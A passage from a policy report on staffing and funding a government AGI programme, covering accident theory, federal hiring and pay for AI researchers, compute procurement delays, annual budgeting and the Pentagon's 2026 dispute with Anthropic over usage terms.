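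Checks also slow work down. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct work, a job of 100 steps will stop about twice when nothing is wrong. Short pauses are easier to tolerate on a flight deck than in a large training run, as the false alarms during GPT-4.5's training showed.

### Perrow, Sagan and the limits of procedure

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which about half of the reactor core melted. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators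 thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before a newly arrived supervisor, who had not formed the same view of the problem, had a second valve closed.

Perrow thought that no organisation could manage such a system well, because unexpected faults require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires instant obedience to a central plan. The carrier crews did both, which partly answers him. Rochlin and colleagues had expected formal orders and salutes, but during flight operations officers of different ranks argued and negotiated almost as equals, and used direct orders only in the rare cases when they could not agree. Air traffic control is weaker evidence against Perrow. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling, and he would agree that a loosely coupled system is easier to run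 safely.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in a command that had money, discipline and many layers of backup. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

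Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. One of its tasks was to watch the base's warning radar, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications line. If it had crashed into the base, commanders might have mistaken the sudden loss of contact for an attack. Secrecy and fear of blame made it harder for the military commands to learn from such incidents, and a secret AGI programme would have both.

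La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had described how a few organisations kept accidents rare, and had never claimed that good organisation could rule them out. None of the near misses that Sagan found ended in a nuclear explosion, and the officer on the runway was a check that worked, but Sagan gave luck much of the credit. There were too few events to tell how much of the record was luck. Both sides' evidence supports giving a programme slack wherever possible, for example by keeping saved copies of a model. Publishing a model's weights leaves no slack.

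### Which AGI tasks resemble reactor operation

Running a data centre is the closest match. Chips and cables fail often enough to give technicians constant practice, and the technicians know in advance what the correct state is and can tell whether a repair has worked. Written rules, separate approvals and frequent drills also suit the work of controlling who may enter a building or copy model weights. But security differs from running a reactor because spies deliberately look for errors that every checker misses.

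Ordinary staff can also run a fixed test once experts have written it and decided what counts as a pass. They can keep the conditions identical, record every result and refuse to release a model that fails. But they may not be able to tell when a test has stopped measuring what it should, a problem OpenAI ran into when it discovered that its private test code contained copied material.

Choosing a research direction is very different from these tasks. Nobody can rehearse it hundreds of times, and a checker has no correct answer to compare the choice with. If the choice is wrong, a rival's success exposes the error too late for a second opinion to help.

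To interpret a new result, someone who sees an odd reading has to ask what caused it, even if restoring the usual reading would be quicker. The physicists lost the contest at Oak Ridge because they had this habit. But a technician who followed standard procedure for each symptom of GPT-4.5's PyTorch bug would have left the bug in place.

A programme could divide some decisions between ordinary staff and researchers. A night-shift operator could have authority to pause a run when a reading crosses a set limit, while a researcher decides what the reading means and whether to resume. Oak Ridge worked in roughly this way. Tennessee Eastman employed many thousands of people there, and by Reynolds's count about 250 people from Berkeley worked beside them at the peak, explaining the process and continuing to improve it.

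## Hiring and keeping technical experts

Even a programme that gave its routine work to ordinary staff would need some researchers who can interpret unexpected results. The US government finds such people hard to hire. Its usual hiring process takes more than three months, and the first screening is often done by personnel staff who don't know the field. The salary it offers may be a small fraction of what a leading AI company pays.

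### From job description to first day

Hiring begins when a manager writes a position description, which sets out the job's duties. Personnel staff use it to place the job in an occupational series and give it a grade, normally on the General Schedule, the 15-grade scale that covers most federal office workers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, sets the standards, but agencies have some discretion in how they hire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains.

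Federal job categories can fit the work badly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, recruits some of its researchers as information technology staff. Its job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, first requires every applicant to show attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. It then requires a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering. Research experience counts towards that year, whether paid or unpaid, but a doctorate alone does not.

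The agency then announces the job publicly, and applicants send a résumé and usually rate their own skills in a questionnaire. About 90% of announcements open to the public relied only on this questionnaire and a résumé check by personnel staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024). An applicant who claims to be an expert at everything can therefore outrank a better one who answers honestly. A personnel officer who has never trained a model may also reject a strong researcher whose résumé doesn't use the announcement's wording.

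Candidates who pass go on a ranked list called a certificate. Agencies usually sort them into broad quality groups and put veterans with hiring preference first within each group. A manager needs approval to choose someone else in the same group over one of these veterans. The manager interviews people from the list and chooses one. If nobody on it can do the job, the manager may have to start again.

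Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal 2024, across all occupations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 55 of those days passed between the request to hire and the candidate's acceptance, and the other 46 before the first day at work. A 2025 plan told agencies to bring the total below 80 days, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Office of Personnel Management's long-standing model of an 80-day hire includes 15 days for evaluating applications, 15 for interviews and selection, and 10 for the initial security check.

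A job with access to secrets takes longer to fill. Investigators look into the candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and in early 2025 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. Agencies can sometimes grant interim access, but a researcher with another offer has little reason to wait. Dropouts also add up over the hiring process. If a fifth of the remaining good candidates drop out at each of five steps, only about a third are left at the end.

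Specialists can take over the screening. In 2019 OPM and the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the White House, tried this with the health department and the National Park Service. Experts in the field wrote the criteria, read the résumés and interviewed applicants, and personnel staff applied veterans' preference only to those who had passed. The Chance to Compete Act, passed in December 2024, supports this approach, and the 2025 plan tells agencies to stop relying on self-assessment. But a new AI agency would have few experts to assess applicants, and screening would take time away from their research. Its first few appointments would therefore affect the quality of all the later ones.

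CAISI avoids some of these steps because it has direct-hire authority, which OPM can grant where there is a severe shortage of candidates. It sends every applicant who meets the minimum standard to the hiring manager, without ranking them or applying veterans' preference. Managers don't always use such powers. The Federation of American Scientists noted that in fiscal 2024, 26% of managers did not know which hiring flexibilities they had.

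### What the government can pay

Pay on the General Schedule stops at $197,200 in 2026. An agency can ask for critical pay authority for a post that needs exceptional expertise. This raises the ceiling to $253,100, or higher with the president's approval, but the law allows only 800 such posts across the government. A special pay system can also take years to build. In 2014, Congress let the Department of Homeland Security create one for cybersecurity specialists, but the department didn't open it until November 2021.

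AI companies pay far more than governments do. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That summer, the press reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, which was extraordinary even for the industry.

| Employer or pay rule | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| General Schedule ceiling, 2026 | $197,200 |
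| UK AI Security Institute, highest pay below senior leaders | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| US critical pay authority, normal ceiling, 2026 | $253,100 |
| Most that a US contractor could charge the government for one employee, 2025 | $671,000, with narrow exceptions |
| OpenAI, average stock award, 2025 | About $1.5 million, on top of salary |

The programme could easily afford market pay. Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers, and paying 300 people $2 million each would cost $600 million a year. That is about half a percent of the $122 billion that a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would spend in its peak year. The difficulty is political, since Congress would have to let hundreds of public employees earn several times the president's salary of $400,000.

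### Reasons to join and to leave

Some researchers accept the lower pay. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination is important and under-resourced. Many of his colleagues gave up pay packages worth millions for what some called a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

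The AI Security Institute advertises driven colleagues, influence over how governments treat AI, plenty of compute, early access to unreleased models, and enough support staff for researchers to work quickly. This evidence comes from a recruiter and from people who accepted jobs there. People who turned the institute down might give different reasons, and would probably mention pay more often.

A state AGI programme could offer more compute than any safety institute, and perhaps more than any company. It would be less attractive to people who want to publish, because much of the work would be secret. The secrecy would deter academics more than staff at the leading companies, which already keep many of their methods secret.

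People can also leave because of an agency's mission. In February 2025, 21 employees of the US DOGE Service, formerly the US Digital Service, resigned together and wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. Job security, traditionally a reason to accept government pay, has also weakened. A CAISI recruit may have to serve a one-year trial, and the job then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest.

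### Recruitment and losses in Washington

OPM announced the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government* that the government relied heavily on contractors and lacked its own AI talent. He expected the first offers within 30 to 45 days. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech* that the jobs paid $150,000 to $200,000 and drew more than 10,000 applications.

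The later stages went slowly. By April 2026 OPM had vetted just over 700 candidates and sent their names to agencies on shared certificates, which are lists that several agencies can hire from. Kupor told FedScoop that some offers had gone out, but he wasn't sure whether anyone had started (*OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). In May the programme reported about 200 hires, around 10 of whom had started work. By 18 November it had 500 engineers, half its original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

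The government can evidently attract young engineers at this level of pay, and 500 in eleven months is an achievement by federal standards. But the first ten took about five months to start work. The Tech Force recruits people to modernise agencies' software, so its results are weak evidence of whether the government could attract someone who has led a frontier training run.

Meanwhile, the government lost over 16,500 people in IT roles between January 2025 and June 2026, according to OPM data reported in FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. That is 33 for every engineer now in the Tech Force, although many of those who left did routine support work. In March 2025 the administration closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies. OPM then went back to methods the Biden administration had used, such as programmes for technologists and job postings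 shared between agencies, according to Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. In August OPM told agencies to put technical recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that a third of outside hires be early-career workers, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*.

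CAISI, which needs people much closer to the frontier, has had $10 million a year for three years. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing models could easily earn more elsewhere and that CAISI should recruit them for temporary tours. The bill under discussion would double CAISI's budget, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported.

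CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lost the job within days in April 2026, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of its parent agency has since run CAISI alongside his own job.

That autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre can therefore no longer offer recruits public credit for their work. Some people told AP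 that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and prominence. But a researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job would still have to consider that the centre has changed its name and had three leaders in one year.

### How Britain recruited from the laboratories

The UK institute hired people the US government has struggled to hire, without paying much more. Its top pay for researchers, £145,000, is almost the same in dollars as the General Schedule ceiling, and the range in its job notice, *Expression of Interest*, starts at £65,000. Much of this pay is a special allowance for technical talent on top of ordinary civil service pay, so the government did not have to change the pay of everyone else in the same grade.

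Political support helped from the start. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023 after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its first chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Recruits could expect quick access to ministers and companies. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after the model's announcement.

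The AI Security Institute's early recruits probably made later hiring easier. Its job listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* tells applicants that they will work with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Senior researchers can also judge candidates themselves, which a new agency's personnel staff cannot. The London location helps too, because DeepMind has its headquarters there and many specialists can change employers without moving house.

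The institute also hires people who aren't British citizens. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. For at least some posts, the institute sponsors recruits who have no security clearance, although they should normally have lived in Britain for five years.

In May 2026 The New York Times put the staff at roughly 100, drawn from companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, or some $88 million. OpenAI's commitment to compute for 2026 is more than 500 times as large. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

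Britain has shown that a government can hire a hundred or so capable researchers on civil service pay. These researchers study finished models and do not learn how the companies trained them. To build a frontier model, a state would need several times as many people, including engineers who have run the largest clusters. The few who care most about public service may already have joined, so the next thousand would probably want higher pay.

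When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to apply the EU's AI Act, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The office filled most of these posts fairly quickly, reporting more than 125 staff in 2025, but this total is a poor measure of its technical strength because many of the staff do legal and policy work. It recruited many of the technologists as contract agents, who have fixed terms and must normally be EU citizens.

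### Routes round the ordinary rules

Excepted appointments let an agency hire without the usual public competition. The US Digital Service used them to hire engineers for two-year terms, up to four years in total. These appointments save time, but the pay ceiling usually still applies, and when someone leaves after two years, the agency loses what they learned about its systems.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets agencies borrow people from universities, non-profit research organisations and national laboratories. The home employer can keep paying them, so their salaries can exceed the federal ceiling. Ordinary companies, which employ most frontier researchers, don't qualify.

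The Tech Force also brings in managers nominated by partner firms, including OpenAI, xAI and Palantir. They take unpaid leave to work for the government. The plan was for about 100 managers, with the first due to start around the beginning of June 2026. According to Jacobs, Kupor said that OPM was writing ethics rules so that the managers would not lose their stock options.

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's product chief and a former head of research at OpenAI. The Army expected each of them to work about 120 hours a year, or three weeks. That is enough time to advise on a purchase or comment on a plan, but not to direct a research programme.

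For a large programme, employment by a contractor-operated laboratory is the most useful of these routes. The staff work for a university or company, so the General Schedule doesn't apply. The government limits how much of each employee's pay a contractor can charge to it, but in 2025 the limit was more than three times the General Schedule ceiling. Agencies can also make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. These laboratories also employ foreign scientists, whom the ordinary civil service mostly cannot hire.

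All these routes can bring in people with a stake in the decisions they are supposed to make. A US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their financial interests, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. Employees with a conflict can sell their shares or stay out of the decision. But an official who had to stay out of anything affecting OpenAI would be of little use when the main question was whether to allocate public compute to OpenAI's method.

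Experts who sell their shares when they join government can give up a lot of money. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth said the decision wasn't trivial but that he had made the right choice. Letting secondees keep their stock options will attract more of them, but their work in government may affect the value of the companies they return to.

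Burns's removal illustrates the opposite danger. Experience at a leading AI company is the best preparation for judging frontier models, and almost all of that experience comes from a handful of firms. An administration that disqualifies people for having worked at one will be left mostly with people who have never built a frontier model. Disclosure, recusal and a temporary ban on former officials returning to the same company would address much of the concern about conflicts of interest while excluding fewer experts, although each rule would also deter some applicants.

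### Whether a crisis would bring them in

Supporters of a state programme can reply that these are peacetime figures. In the Second World War, leading physicists left their universities for Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico that generally paid academics close to their old salaries. If the public believed that AI threatened national survival, far more researchers might take temporary government jobs than do now. The British recruits are some evidence for this, since they gave up a great deal of money in peacetime.

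But wartime scientists gave up academic salaries, and a researcher today might give up several million dollars a year. The Army also assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to Los Alamos, where they made up a large part of the workforce by 1945. And a physicist who wanted to work on an American bomb in 1943 had only one project to join, whereas an AI researcher who wants to help in an emergency can stay at a company and work on a government contract, as long as the companies still exist.

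If the state took over the companies, it would inherit their staff but would then have to keep them. A consortium that left researchers on company payrolls, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, would avoid the federal pay scale, but anyone who worked on its secrets would still need a security clearance.

Many of the best AI researchers could not get a security clearance under present rules. The United States normally gives clearances only to citizens. Non-citizens can get at most limited access, for a particular purpose and never to top-secret material. Among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a major AI conference. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these people have since become American citizens.

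The Manhattan Project made exceptions for foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that achieved the first nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and the government had classed him as an enemy alien until that October. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The government accepted a risk with both men, but the project would have been weaker if it had excluded every foreigner.

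The same trade-off would be harder for an AGI programme, because protecting model weights from Chinese intelligence is one of the main reasons to set one up. If the programme excluded Chinese citizens, it would lose some of the strongest people in the field, and a few might return to China and work for a competitor. It could instead divide the work so that researchers without clearance developed methods on smaller models, while cleared staff handled the largest runs and the weights. But the people who best understood a method might then be unable to examine a large run that used it when something went wrong.

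## How a government buys computing and AI

Once a programme has hired researchers, it must also buy them chips. To buy a $1 billion cluster for training models, for example, officials at a US agency have to ask for the money, describe the machine, let suppliers compete, defend their choice against the losing bidders and test what arrives. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that the Pentagon's contracting process can take time but exists partly to protect taxpayers. The rules make it harder for officials to favour a friend and for suppliers to overcharge or deliver a machine that doesn't work.

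### From budget request to acceptance

| Step | Usual time | What the rule protects | How fast-changing chips upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Planning starts about 18 months before the fiscal year | The president can weigh the cluster against other uses of the money | The agency estimates a price before the chips exist |
| Appropriation | Eight months from the February budget to 1 October, often longer | Congress controls spending | A late vote delays the order |
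| Requirement and market research | Months | Bidders compete on equal terms to supply something they can really deliver | A detailed requirement describes last year's chip |
| Solicitation | Usually at least 30 days | Any qualified supplier can bid | A better chip may come out after bidding closes |
| Evaluation and award | Weeks to years | Officials can't change the criteria to suit a favourite | They can't reward an improvement that the criteria leave out |
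| Bid protest | Up to 100 days | An outsider looks for errors and favouritism | The design ages while work stands still |
| Delivery | Months to more than a year | The contract holds the supplier to a price and a date | An obsolete machine can arrive exactly as ordered |
| Acceptance | Weeks to months | The government doesn't pay in full for a machine that fails | The tests may reflect an older kind of work |

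The best official figures cover only the middle of this sequence, from the day an agency asks for bids to the day it awards the contract, so they leave out the time officials spend deciding what to ask for. According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon's median fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 days in 2022 for contracts and orders above $250,000, most of them far smaller than a computing cluster. For those above $50 million, GAO found that the median rose by 70 days over the same period. GAO also studied 129 contracts for weapon systems, which took from less than a month to more than four years to award, according to HSToday.

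The process used to be slower for computers. In a sample GAO examined in the mid-1990s, federal computing contracts worth $25 million or more took an average of 669 days to award. Some needed approval from a second agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), until Congress abolished that step in 1996.

After the award, a losing bidder can protest to GAO. If the bidder files promptly, the agency normally has to suspend work on the contract, although it can override the suspension for urgent reasons. GAO has 100 days to decide, and it met this deadline in every case in fiscal 2025, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*. Bidders filed 1,688 cases that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report*. GAO decided 380 on their merits and upheld 53 of them, or 14%.

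That percentage understates how often protesters succeed. They got some form of relief in 52% of cases. JD Supra's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* explains that agencies often correct a decision voluntarily before GAO rules. Protest filings have fallen 39% since 2016, but a supplier that has just lost a billion-dollar sale can easily afford the lawyers.

A dispute can also go to court, where it may last much longer. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on a cloud-computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion, and in October 2019 it chose Microsoft. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after it first asked for bids.

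Even without a dispute, a supplier can deliver late, as Intel did when it delivered the Energy Department's Aurora supercomputer several years behind schedule. Officials can withhold payment until the machine passes its acceptance tests, which gives them some power over the supplier but doesn't make up for the delay.

### The cost of a fixed design

If performance per dollar doubles every T years, and an agency fixes the design of a machine d years before delivery, the machine offers

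2^(−d/T)

of the performance that the same money would buy in a fresh choice on the day it arrives. With T = 2 and d = 1.5, that is 59%.

Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years for chips bought between 2023 and 2025, which lowers the result to 54%. The agency's $1 billion would buy what $540 million could buy on delivery day. The 90% range for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so the result could lie between 48% and 64%. An older Epoch AI estimate of 2.07 years, for the GPUs typically used in machine learning, would give 61%.

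Progress is also uneven. Performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. An agency that fixed its design 18 months before buying would have got 92% as much performance per dollar as one that chose at the time of purchase at the slower rate, but only 35% at the faster one. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as its H100. A contract that required H100s would therefore have bought only 43% as much computing for the same money, and nobody writing it in early 2024 could have known how much better the next generation would be.

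These figures use chips' peak performance and leave out buildings and networks, which improve more slowly. Companies also have to commit to chips well before they arrive. A company that fixes its order a year ahead gets 67% of the computing it would get by choosing at delivery. The agency takes six months longer, so it gets about 18% less computing than the company. Closing that gap would be expensive, but a large budget could cover it.

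The same formula can show when a safeguard is worth its delay. If the design stays fixed, a 100-day protest lowers the machine's relative performance by about 11%, so the delay is worthwhile if the protest saves the agency from overpaying by 20%. The calculation leaves out the experiments that researchers could have run in those 100 days, which may be the greater loss if a rival is close behind.

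An agency can shorten the time between choosing chips and receiving them without shortening the whole purchase. It can specify the work the cluster must do and let the supplier choose the chips six months before delivery, which would preserve about 82% of the value. The supplier will charge for promising performance from chips it hasn't yet tested, and officials will have to judge whether it can deliver that performance.

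Models change faster than chips. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the leading model had kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. An 18-month purchase takes about eleven times as long, so it makes little sense to spend that time choosing one particular model, even though the same company may take the lead several times. A contract for access to whatever models each supplier currently offers would stay useful for longer, especially if officials kept comparing the models after signing it.

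Security checks can take as long as the purchase. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. The clearance applies to the company, so a new model doesn't require another one, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use.

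### Open and narrow competitions

Officials who don't know which technology will work best can describe the problem and let suppliers propose answers. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on US Air Force research awards to small companies. The Air Force had traditionally announced narrow topics, each describing a technology it wanted. In 2018 it also began open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

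Evaluators scored the proposals, and those above a cut-off won. Howell and colleagues compared companies just above the line with companies just below it, since companies with nearly equal scores should be similar in everything except the award. This method, called regression discontinuity, separates the effect of winning from the effect of already being a stronger company.

Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital by about 5 percentage points, from an average of around 8%. It also raised the chance of a later defence contract outside the small-business programme by about 7.5 points. Winning a narrow competition had no measurable effect on either, but it made further awards from the small-business programme more likely. This suggests that narrow topics mostly kept the Air Force's regular suppliers in business.

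First-stage awards were smaller in open competitions, typically $50,000 against $150,000 in narrow ones, so more generous funding can't explain the better results. Open competitions also attracted younger companies, so part of the benefit may come from who applied. But among the narrow competitions, less specific topics also had better results, which suggests that how tightly a topic is specified itself affects results.

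Venture capital and later contracts are only indirect signs that a technology worked, and a $50,000 award is very different from a billion-dollar cluster. The finding applies most directly to research directions, where an open call should attract varied ideas and so help a programme find one outstanding one. For the cluster, the nearest equivalent to an open call is a request for a certain amount of training work per day, without specifying the chip.

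### The rewrite of the rulebook

Most of these steps follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite it and keep only the rules that are required by law or necessary for sound purchasing. The FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, first issued model text that agencies could adopt temporarily in place of the old rules. Many have done so and already award contracts on the new terms.

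The second phase is to make the changes permanent. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the council planned 12 proposed rules. It published four in June 2026, covering 20 parts of the FAR, and four more in September, covering another 16. According to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), each batch has a 30-day comment period, and the proposals go further than the temporary text. The council had not published the last four by the start of December.

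The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) says the new approach saves months in closing out lower-risk settlements, which happens after the purchase. It also wants a public review of the rules at least every four years to keep them from building up again. GAO's figures on award times end in 2022, so they can't show whether agencies now buy faster.

The rewrite may help an AGI programme in the months around the contract award. Shorter rules leave fewer clauses to argue over and give officials more discretion, which is useful if they know how to use it. But the council can't repeal the laws on competition and bid protests or change how Congress approves funding.

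In July the council also changed its temporary text to carry out a presidential order favouring fixed-price contracts, under which the supplier pays for any overrun. Such contracts work well for buying a cluster of chips with known prices, but much less well for developing a new research method, because nobody can price work that may fail. A careful supplier will either refuse the contract or add a large margin.

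### Faster ways to buy

Agencies can already avoid much of the ordinary procurement process. The law lets them limit competition when the need is unusually urgent or when open bidding would endanger national security, and an agency running an AGI programme could probably use both exceptions. Limiting competition would save months, but officials would lose the competing offers that help them tell whether a price is fair.

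Other transaction agreements, which are contracts mostly for research and prototypes, go further because most procurement rules don't cover them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed them for AI work with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, after signing a similar one with OpenAI in June. Officials can negotiate almost any terms. NASA, for example, has used its own version to pay companies when they reach milestones. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can move to full production without another competition, so a small prototype award can decide who gets a very large contract. In exchange for this flexibility, the Pentagon usually gives up standard cost data and audit rights, and losing bidders have little chance to protest.

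In commercial-item buying, the agency treats the product as something that private customers also buy. It accepts much of the supplier's normal paperwork and relies on market prices instead of examining costs. This works well for standard chips, but a model supplier's normal terms may include limits on use. In a related method, the commercial solutions opening, the agency invites proposals over a long period. The *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* notes that federal data can't confirm supporters' claim that this method is fast, because the records hold the date when an agency opened the invitation but not the date when each proposal arrived. A one-month purchase may therefore look like a one-year purchase.

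GSA can also negotiate once for the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to provide their models to federal agencies for $1, and Anthropic's offer also covered Congress and the courts. But agencies can't infer the later price from an introductory one, and staff who have built their work around a model are in a weak position when the discount ends. Agencies can also lose a central agreement all at once, as they did when GSA withdrew Claude in February 2026.

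Priority orders under the Defense Production Act, such as the DX rating the U.S.-China Commission recommended, shorten the wait for delivery. This could be decisive if Nvidia had sold its chips a year in advance. But it wouldn't increase the number of chips, and officials would still have to choose the right ones. The customers who had to wait longer would include the AI companies, possibly the ones the programme depended on for its models.

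### Money one year at a time

Congress normally votes money for one fiscal year at a time, although the Pentagon can spend research funds over two years and equipment funds over three. Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four fiscal years since 1977. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which holds agencies near the previous year's spending and generally bars new programmes. The government ran on continuing resolutions for all of fiscal 2025. The following year began with a 43-day shutdown because Congress didn't pass one.

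A continuing resolution generally blocks new programmes and holds existing ones to roughly the previous year's funding. Both restrictions would hurt an AGI programme, which would be new in its first year and would probably need several times as much money in its second. If a continuing resolution delayed the order for a computing cluster by five months and the design stayed fixed, the cluster would lose about 16% of its relative performance. Congress can write an exception for a programme it cares about, but the programme's supporters have to secure one each time.

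A company that builds a power plant or a data centre for one customer expects years of payments, but a US agency generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't approved. This is why the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation of multiyear contracting authority matters. Congress can commit money years ahead, as it did in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside several years of subsidies for semiconductor factories in a single vote. But legislators who fund a programme in advance lose their yearly opportunity to stop it if it goes wrong.

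Britain's planned supercomputer in Edinburgh went through a larger reversal. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the city for a machine about 50 times as powerful as the existing national supercomputer. After Labour won the 2024 election, it withdrew the £800 million promised for the project in August, saying that its predecessors had announced the project without funding it. By then the University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a building for the machine. Labour revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

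At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, the same real budget would have bought about 40% more performance after the ten-month pause than before it, provided that officials chose the hardware afresh. But researchers lost ten months of progress towards a machine they needed, and suppliers learned that a British announcement might be reversed after an election. A similar pause would do much more harm to an AGI programme, which would have to keep a specialised team together and hold its place in the queue for chips. Companies also cancel data centres, but a change of government doesn't threaten all their projects at once.

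### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can lose government business for political reasons even when users are satisfied with its product. In the earlier JEDI dispute, Amazon claimed that it lost the contract because of Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos. The Pentagon's inspector general couldn't determine whether this was true, because the White House limited what officials could tell investigators. Much more evidence is available about Anthropic's case.

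Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that, outside negotiations over usage terms, government customers had given only positive feedback on its performance. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent clause in every AI contract.

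Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions.

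Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He accused it of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A day earlier, Amodei had written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

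The formal designation followed on 3 March and was based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

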